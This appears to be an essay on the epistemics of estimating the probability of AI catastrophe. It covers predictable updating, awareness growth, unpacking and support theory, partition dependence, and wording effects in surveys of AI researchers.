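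*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. He said in 2023 that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him not to worry, but nobody had. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. That nobody had convinced him is some evidence of danger, but he had been asking for only a few weeks.

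A reader who has already lowered their overall risk estimate to correct for one-sidedness shouldn't discount each new scenario again for the same reason. Someone at 80,000 Hours described making this kind of correction in a comment. They partly defer to experts with high estimates, then lower the result because of worries like Sempere's, which is part of why they end up near 5%.

### Revisions a person can see coming

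Because most writers look for disasters, it may seem that a person's total must keep rising. But a rational person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example of the forgetful friend, the person had an 82.4% chance of hearing about a new scenario and a 17.6% chance of hearing nothing, so the average was

0.824 × 18.4% + 0.176 × 4.5% ≈ 16%.

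The person could be fairly sure that their total would rise and still be right to leave it at 16% until it did. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, says it is a common mistake to think that you should never be able to predict which way your estimate will move. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You will very probably become more confident, but there is a 1% chance that your confidence will drop to zero.

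In his other example, you are on a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. You also think there is a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. You expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, at which point your credence in dying rises to 10%. Likewise, someone who expects AGI to arrive and to turn out well can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches.

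A person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This limits the chance they can give to becoming much more worried. The chance they give to their credence ever reaching *x* times its present size can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone at 16% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 32%, and at most 20% to ever reaching 80%.

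Now suppose the person thinks there is a 70% chance that new scenarios will take them to 22% within five years, and a 30% chance that they will still be at 16%. The average is

0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 16% = 20.2%.

Nothing they foresee would lower their total, so they should raise it to 20.2% now. They could justify staying at 16% only if they expected their total to fall to 2% in the other 30% of cases, perhaps because somebody had found a defence against nearly every route.

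Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own 2021 report. The report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant AI systems, which implied that once such systems existed, he would on average think catastrophe about 8% likely. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he raised his estimate before such machines existed.

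This reasoning assumes that you trust your later judgement. Carlsmith's example is someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That gives them no reason to think it more likely today. Similarly, someone who expects a series of gripping disaster stories to inflate their estimate should plan to resist the increase rather than adopt it early. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future judgement about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency, since it may have been wrong.

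Many people's estimates of the risk, including Carlsmith's, go up and down from day to day. One of his readers worked out how often this should happen. From 20%, the chance of reaching 30% is at most 2/3. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most 7/8, because credence in survival would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times is therefore less than half a percent. Someone who expects to go back and forth all year is probably reacting to whatever they read last.

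### Ideas that nobody can state yet

The boatman knows what the sign would say. Nobody can say what an undescribed scenario contains, so it isn't obvious that the same constraint applies. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it can. Under their principle of Awareness Reflection, if you predict that the only thing that will happen to you is that you become aware of more possibilities, your credence in any proposition you can already state should equal your expected later credence in it. Let P⁺₁ to P⁺ₙ be the sets of credences you might end up with, and let *k*₁ to *k*ₙ be the chances you now give to ending up with each. Then for any such proposition A,

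P(A) = *k*₁ × P⁺₁(A) + … + *k*ₙ × P⁺ₙ(A).

In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. If you expect to give this third possibility more than 0.2 once you have thought of it, you should already give it more than 0.2. Your later self will be as rational and well informed as you are, and aware of more, so you have good reason to defer to it.

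They support the principle with a betting argument. Suppose you give a 50% chance to ending up at 30% for AI catastrophe, but you now think that, even if you do, catastrophe will be only 20% likely. You will then regard each of these deals as fair:

- You sell, for £10, a ticket that pays £100 if you end up at 30% and there is a catastrophe.
- You sell, for £10, a ticket that pays £20 if you don't end up at 30%.
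- You buy, for £5, a ticket that pays £10 if you do end up at 30%.
- If you do end up at 30%, you buy, for £30, a ticket that pays £100 if there is a catastrophe.

If you don't end up at 30%, you receive £20, pay out £25 and lose £5. If you do, the two £100 tickets cancel out, so you receive £30, pay out £35 and again lose £5. Nobody could settle a bet on human extinction, but the certain loss shows that your credences are inconsistent.

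Steele and Stefánsson argue that you can predict how a new idea will affect your credence in things you already understand, even if you don't know what the idea will be. They are replying to the objection that you can't plan for an idea you don't have. "AI causes a catastrophe" is one of the things you already understand. Their similar example is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody can list all the side effects, but a policymaker might expect the unforeseen ones to be bad because major new technologies have had bad surprises before. Someone who reads AI scenarios can use their own history in the same way. If each of the last ten scenarios raised their total credence in an AI catastrophe by a percentage point and nothing lowered it, they need a reason to expect the eleventh to have no effect.

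The principle doesn't apply to someone who has no definite expectation about their later credences, and many people may have no such expectation about ideas that nobody has had yet. It also excludes what Steele and Stefánsson call "epistemic interferences", such as mind-altering drugs or an experience that changes a person's whole system of beliefs without improving it.

Awareness Reflection also permits large revisions, as long as they average out to zero in expectation. If your credence in an AI catastrophe is 16% today, you could be certain that the next scenario will change it to either 8% or 24%, and think the two equally likely. Reverse Bayesianism would forbid both changes if the scenario only divided up "AI causes a catastrophe".

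### The sceptic who couldn't imagine it

Some people have a low estimate because they can't think how AI could cause a catastrophe. They assume that if there were a way, they would probably have thought of it. Suppose such a sceptic would otherwise put the risk at 10%. They believe that in a dangerous world they would have had a 90% chance of thinking of a convincing route, and that in a safe world they would have thought of none. Having thought of none, they arrive at

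(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%.

Then somebody shows the sceptic a convincing route they had never thought of. The sceptic concludes that, even in a dangerous world, they had only a 50% chance of thinking of one. Their failure to do so now supports an estimate of 5.3%, before they give the new route any credence of its own. A second surprise might cut the 50% to 30%, which would raise the estimate to 7.2%, but no amount of evidence about the limits of their imagination could raise it above 10%.

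In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus refuses to rely on that premise. He says he finds it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, but adds that "Poverty-of-the-imagination arguments don't have a great track record". Some people couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight or nuclear weapons, and he asks who in 1990 foresaw social networks with a billion users. These examples are selected too, since people remember the unimaginable things that happened and forget the ones that didn't. The examples show that failing to imagine a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, but they don't show how weak it is.

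Marcus also has reasons for doubt that don't depend on which scenarios he can imagine. People are resourceful and live all over the globe, so killing everyone would be hard even on purpose. COVID killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubts that a nuclear war would reach every part of the Earth. The farm-software scenario doesn't remove this obstacle, because people who farm without computers would still have food. It might change his estimate more for what he calls catastrophe, an incident that kills at least 1% of the population, but he can already think of many ways that could happen. In one, criminals use AI to shut down the American power grid to profit from a falling stock market, and the United States blames Russia and goes to war.

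### The story as illustration

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence soon, it will most likely use the Earth's resources for its own ends and wipe out humanity in the process. Their argument doesn't rely on any particular route to that outcome. *Book Review* quotes them as saying that they can't predict when this will happen or what the headlines will be in two years, but that the outcome is "an easy call". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Everyone knows the ice will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. They write that half of physics is like this, because "we know where almost all paths lead".

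The ice cube comparison shows that an endpoint can be predictable when the route isn't, but not that superintelligence is such a case. People have watched many ice cubes melt, and physicists can explain why they do, but nobody has watched a superintelligence arrive. The prediction about superintelligence therefore depends on the general argument about what such a system would want and be able to do.

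The book also tells a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the authors chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario from among the plausible ones. They considered a faster one, in which Galvanic simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, entirely plausible, but it would have seemed less plausible to readers. Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, they say they picked the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". Authors with their views would have written a story like this whether the world was safe or dangerous, so its existence is hardly evidence of either.

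A reader who accepts the general argument should therefore barely change their estimate. Suppose their 16% consists of a 20% credence that the argument is sound and an 80% chance of catastrophe if it is. The 80% already includes Sable's route, which is one of the ways the catastrophe could happen. The story should change their total only if it changes their view of a step in the argument. For example, if they had doubted that software could do much in the physical world, the story might raise the 80% to 85%, and the total to 17%.

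Such a reader still has to be open to evidence about the argument itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but their main complaint is that it is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in April 2022, when he wrote a post, recalled by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calling it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem. It is reasonable to stay this pessimistic if the only new information is about routes to catastrophe, but experience with real AI systems can also be evidence about what they want and how well people can control them.

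Carlsmith once heard someone who worried about AI say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. This is inconsistent, because your current estimate should equal the average of your possible future estimates, weighted by their probability. If bad news would raise your estimate, its absence must lower it, at least slightly. The same limits apply to high estimates as to low ones, so someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to their estimate ever falling to 99%. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, and calls that "an insane degree of confidence".

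Readers can test whether they are treating a story as evidence or as illustration by imagining that somebody refutes it. Suppose a reader raises their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 16% to 19% after reading about Sable, and an engineer then shows that a crucial step in the story couldn't work. If the reader stays at 19% because they think a superintelligence would surely find another way, they are relying on the general argument, which they had already counted in the 16%.

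## What spelling out scenarios does to stated probabilities

Someone can regard a scenario as only an illustration and still state a higher probability of catastrophe after reading it. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that the probability people give an event depends partly on how fully it is described. Replacing a general description with a list of specific ways the event could happen is called unpacking. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe" might become "AI causes a catastrophe through an engineered virus, a takeover, a famine or in some other way". Both descriptions cover the same futures, so a coherent person would give them the same probability, but people often give them different ones.

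### The car that wouldn't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported the founding experiments in *Fault trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram of what could go wrong with a system, with a branch for each kind of failure. One of theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. Its seven main branches were a weak battery, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". A group of experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

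People given a shortened tree were "quite insensitive" to what it left out and moved far too few cases to "all other problems". Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't stop cars from failing in that way, so the cases from that branch should all have moved there. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the group with the full tree put 40 cases under the three removed branches and 8 under "all other problems". The group with the shortened tree should then have put 48 under "all other problems".

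The experiments also showed that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches changed people's judgements only slightly. But people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches covering the same causes. If AI scenarios work the same way, ten more pages about how an AI might seize power could change people's probability estimates less than dividing "AI takeover" into "takeover by force" and "takeover by persuasion".

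*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three reasons people might neglect "all other problems". They may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree's designer to have included everything important. The experiment found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories made the problem worse. Both could affect P(doom). Someone who can't think of undescribed catastrophes may reserve too little credence for them, and someone who isn't sure whether "AI takeover" includes bribing officials may not count bribery anywhere.

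### Doctors and "none of the above"

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same neglect among doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their probabilities had to add up to 100%.

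| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" covers the same illnesses in both columns, but the doctors thought it much more likely when the list named three of those illnesses. (The figures for ectopic pregnancy follow by subtraction.) The longer list reminded the doctors of illnesses they already knew about, such as appendicitis, but had overlooked or given too little weight. Steele and Stefánsson would also count that as a form of limited awareness.

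The longer list also changed the relative probability of the two illnesses that both groups considered. Doctors given the short list judged gastroenteritis about 1.6 times as likely as ectopic pregnancy, while those given the long list judged the two almost equally likely. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio to stay the same. Perhaps some doctors saw that appendicitis explained the symptoms they had first put down to gastroenteritis, which would be a good reason to break that rule.

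### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. If exactly one of two descriptions A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

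P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s stands for support. Now suppose that A is a general description, and that C and D are the two ways it could come true. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(C or D) ≤ s(C) + s(D).

The first inequality means unpacking a description tends to raise its support, or at least doesn't lower it. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes an example in which people read about a criminal trial. Some judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict, while others judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher.

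The second inequality means that people who judge the parts separately will give them even more support in total. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by describing a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (average answer 14%).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
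- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency in published studies. Asking each of four expert panels about a different AI scenario and then adding up the answers risks the same error, even if the scenarios don't overlap.

The physicians weren't simply exaggerating whatever they had to judge. When medical students in Toronto read about the same patient, half put his chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% on average, and the other half put his chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. With only two possibilities, naming one brings the other to mind, so people neglect neither.

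To see what the theory implies for P(doom), suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has 16 units of support, "humanity survives" has 84, and unpacking either description raises its support by half.

| Description that someone unpacks | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 84 | **16%** |
| Catastrophe only | 24 | 84 | **22.2%** |
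| Survival only | 16 | 126 | **11.3%** |
| Both | 24 | 126 | **16%** |

The second row fits most people who read about AI risk, because writers describe many more disasters than ways to avoid them. *AI Survival Stories* is one of the few attempts to spell out how disaster might be avoided. Reading both kinds of list restores the original 16% here only because the table gives them equally strong effects, and in practice one may have a stronger effect than the other.

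Spelling out possibilities can also change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to another group of medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

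*Support Theory* also reports that the excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies rather than probabilities. A forecaster can therefore imagine 100 futures that start from today's world and count the ones that end in catastrophe. But the mechanics imagined 100 cars and still neglected the missing branches, so this precaution only reduces the problem.

### When more detail lowers the estimate

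Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied how typical the listed cases were. Listing typical cases made no difference, and listing atypical ones lowered people's estimates. Support theory in its original form can't explain that drop. The proposed reason is that people already interpret a category in terms of its typical members, and an atypical list draws their attention to weak examples instead.

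Many new AI scenarios are atypical because writers described the obvious ones long ago, and mentioning an atypical scenario can lower the probability people state. Suppose a survey asks for the probability of "a catastrophe caused by failed farm software or by AI in any other way". Someone who would otherwise have thought of a hostile superintelligence might think mainly about farm software, and give a lower answer than for "a catastrophe caused by AI". That answer is a mistake, because both descriptions cover the same catastrophes.

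In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that unpacking an event, or spelling out its details, could make it seem less likely, especially when people could already bring those details to mind easily. People found the longer description harder to take in and treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. Someone who has followed AI for years may therefore respond to a list of AI dangers differently from someone meeting them for the first time.

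### The pull towards equal shares

The number of entries on a list can affect people's answers too. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjusts for what they know, but not by enough. Their answer therefore depends on how the possibilities are divided up, which is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Forgetting unlisted possibilities can't fully explain the effect.

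A simple formula captures the idea. Let *b* be the probability a person would give if the list had no influence, let *e* be the share of the list's entries that are catastrophes, and let *k* be the strength of the pull. The stated probability is then

(1 − *k*)*b* + *ke*.

If *b* is 16% and *k* is a quarter, which is an invented figure, three lists that cover exactly the same futures produce three different answers:

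| Entries on the list | Share that are catastrophes | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; survival | 1/2 | **24.5%** |
| Five routes to catastrophe; survival | 5/6 | **32.8%** |
| Catastrophe; five kinds of survival | 1/6 | **16.2%** |

Even the plain question "Will AI cause a catastrophe or not?" raises people's estimates, because it suggests two possibilities, and dividing the probability equally would give each 50%.

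A question can suggest such a division without listing the possibilities. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, give two ways of asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people give higher probabilities when asked the first kind of question. In one of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job applicant's chance of success. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a larger field of candidates.

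Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most of the questions about probability, though it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent support for it in one of the probability questions, or in a study where people chose between options instead of stating probabilities. The effect seems to be real, but it may be weaker than the first experiments suggested.

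A tendency to spread probability evenly across the listed options may have affected the 2020 survey of AI researchers. The mean for each of the five named scenarios was 15% to 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give. Respondents' low confidence in their answers makes this effect more likely. But the means can be equal even if no respondent splits probability equally. If six people each give 75% to a different option and 5% to each of the others, all six means are 16.7%. The real answers were closer to this pattern than to equal shares, since respondents disagreed widely. The mean of 25% for "other" also doesn't fit equal shares.

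A survey could test for neglect by showing some researchers only two of the named scenarios. Suppose the people who see all five give 15% to each and 25% to "other". With the shorter list, "other" also covers the three missing scenarios, so it should get

25% + 3 × 15% = 70%.

If it gets only 50%, the researchers have done almost exactly what the Stanford doctors did.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

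The 2020 survey concerned how a catastrophe would happen, given that one did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked how likely one is. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wordings, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out in full, differed in the cause or the deadline:

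| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The 100-year deadline lowered the answers, as it should, but naming a cause raised them. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by advances in AI, so it can't be more likely, but its median probability was twice as high.

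The doubled median makes the difference look larger than it was. Many respondents chose the round numbers 5% or 10%, so the median can double when only about 4 in every 100 change their answers. The median is 5% when 47% of a group answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do.

Chance could explain a difference of that size. Even if the wording made no difference across the whole population of researchers, two random groups this large would differ by at least 4 percentage points about one time in eleven. The 2022 survey is some evidence against chance. Its groups were much smaller (149 and 162 people), but the median was again 5% for one wording and 10% for the other. The order in which AI Impacts lists the medians suggests that the question about control had the higher median in both years.

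Support theory could explain the result, since "inability to control" gives people a mechanism to picture and "future AI advances" doesn't. But the question about control doesn't unpack the broader one, because it names a single cause without adding "or in any other way". It is also ambiguous, and some researchers may have taken it to mean "If people can't control AI, how likely is that to cause extinction?" The answer to that question can consistently be higher than the answer to the broad one. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that describing a route to extinction raises people's estimates.

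For comparison, all the respondents also judged the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. In 2022, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, and in 2023, 38% did. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. So with the same wording, answers changed more from 2022 to 2023 than between the two wordings in 2023.

A much larger gap appeared in the questions about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Before answering, the second group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then named a job they expected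 to be among the last automated. Spelling out the obstacles may have made full automation seem more distant, just as spelling out routes to a catastrophe can make it seem more likely. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, and the questions differed in other ways. For example, only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

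The format of the answer can affect stated probabilities more than the description of the event does. Grace and colleagues report that Karger and his co-authors asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two formats and got answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, almost the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts explains that in the format that produced the low answers, people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own answers as "1 in X".

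The differences between groups of forecasters were much smaller than this. In the same project, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, the most worried group. Those estimates differ by a factor of about 12, while the two formats differed by a factor of nearly a million.

It isn't obvious which format better reflects what people believe. Someone who has just read about lightning may choose a large X because the examples used large numbers, and someone who sees a box for a percentage may never consider an answer below 1%. AI Impacts notes that the effect has been observed only once, and doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something minuscule. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers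 who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI, and had presumably met other examples of rare events, gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

If laypeople's answers can vary this much with the format, a rise of 3 points after they read a scenario is weak evidence by itself that the scenario raised their estimates. To find out, researchers would need to use the same format before and after, and compare the readers with people who read nothing.

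### Inflation or correction

When people give a higher probability to a list of scenarios than to a general description of the same outcome, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The list may have inflated the estimate, or it may have corrected one that was too low because people had overlooked scenarios the description didn't name.

There is evidence that stated probabilities can be too high when possibilities are spelled out and too low when they are not. The Tel Aviv physicians' answers were too high compared with published frequencies, and splitting one branch of a fault tree made it seem more important without adding any causes. But the mechanics who saw the shorter tree clearly put too few cases under "all other problems". Redelmeier and colleagues see unpacking as a partial remedy. They advise doctors to divide broad categories and to compare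 possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with all the others lumped together.

Responses to the survey of AI researchers may also reflect neglect of unlisted scenarios. The 1,345 researchers who rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved could also add an "other" scenario, but only 115 did. Three quarters of those 115 thought their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. The researchers who didn't add a scenario may have had none to add, or may not have wanted to write more in a long survey.

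Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, argue that it can be reasonable to raise an estimate after seeing a list of examples. People rarely try to think of every alternative, and instead form a general impression of how large a category is. Named examples make the category seem larger, and it is rational to give a larger category more probability. A person who reads three plausible AI scenarios they had never considered may likewise want to give the catch-all category more probability.

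The inference is sound only if the examples are a fair guide to the size of the category. Anyone can make a category seem larger by listing more examples of it. In earlier work that Eva and Brooks describe, students lowered their estimate for one diagnosis when they saw alternatives to it, even when experts considered those alternatives implausible. Plausible alternatives had a larger effect, so the students weren't merely counting alternatives, but the implausible ones should have had almost no effect.

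The right correction therefore depends on how a person reached their number. Suppose someone judged each route to catastrophe separately, added the results and got 16%. If they overestimated every route as much as the Tel Aviv physicians overestimated the four outcomes together, their total should be

16% / 1.64 = 9.8%.

Suppose instead that they gave 12% to named catastrophe and 4% to unnamed catastrophe, and neglected the unnamed part as much as the Stanford doctors did. Then the 4% should be

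4% × 69/50 = 5.5%,

and the total 17.5%. Nobody knows whether either ratio carries over from medicine to AI, but the two corrections point in opposite directions.

Researchers can use hospital records to settle which answer about heart attacks is closer to the truth. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, but experiments could still separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask people to list every route to catastrophe they can think of and state a total probability of catastrophe. Some would then read a detailed account of a route on their list, and others an equally vivid account of a route that wasn't on it. If both groups raised their totals by the same amount, vividness would be the likely cause. If only the second group did, the new scenario would have filled a gap in what they had considered. A third group could read an equally detailed story in which humanity survives,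 to check whether spelling out good outcomes lowers the total.

That experiment would show why estimates rise, but not whether the resulting estimates are accurate. To test that, researchers would need questions whose answers they can check, such as whether an AI system will cause a large power cut or a hospital shutdown within a year. They could give some forecasters the general question and others a list of ways the event might happen, then compare the two groups' accuracy over many such questions. If the lists helped, that would be a reason to trust them somewhat more for catastrophes. The result might not carry over, though, because people have far more experience of power cuts than of losing control of their future.
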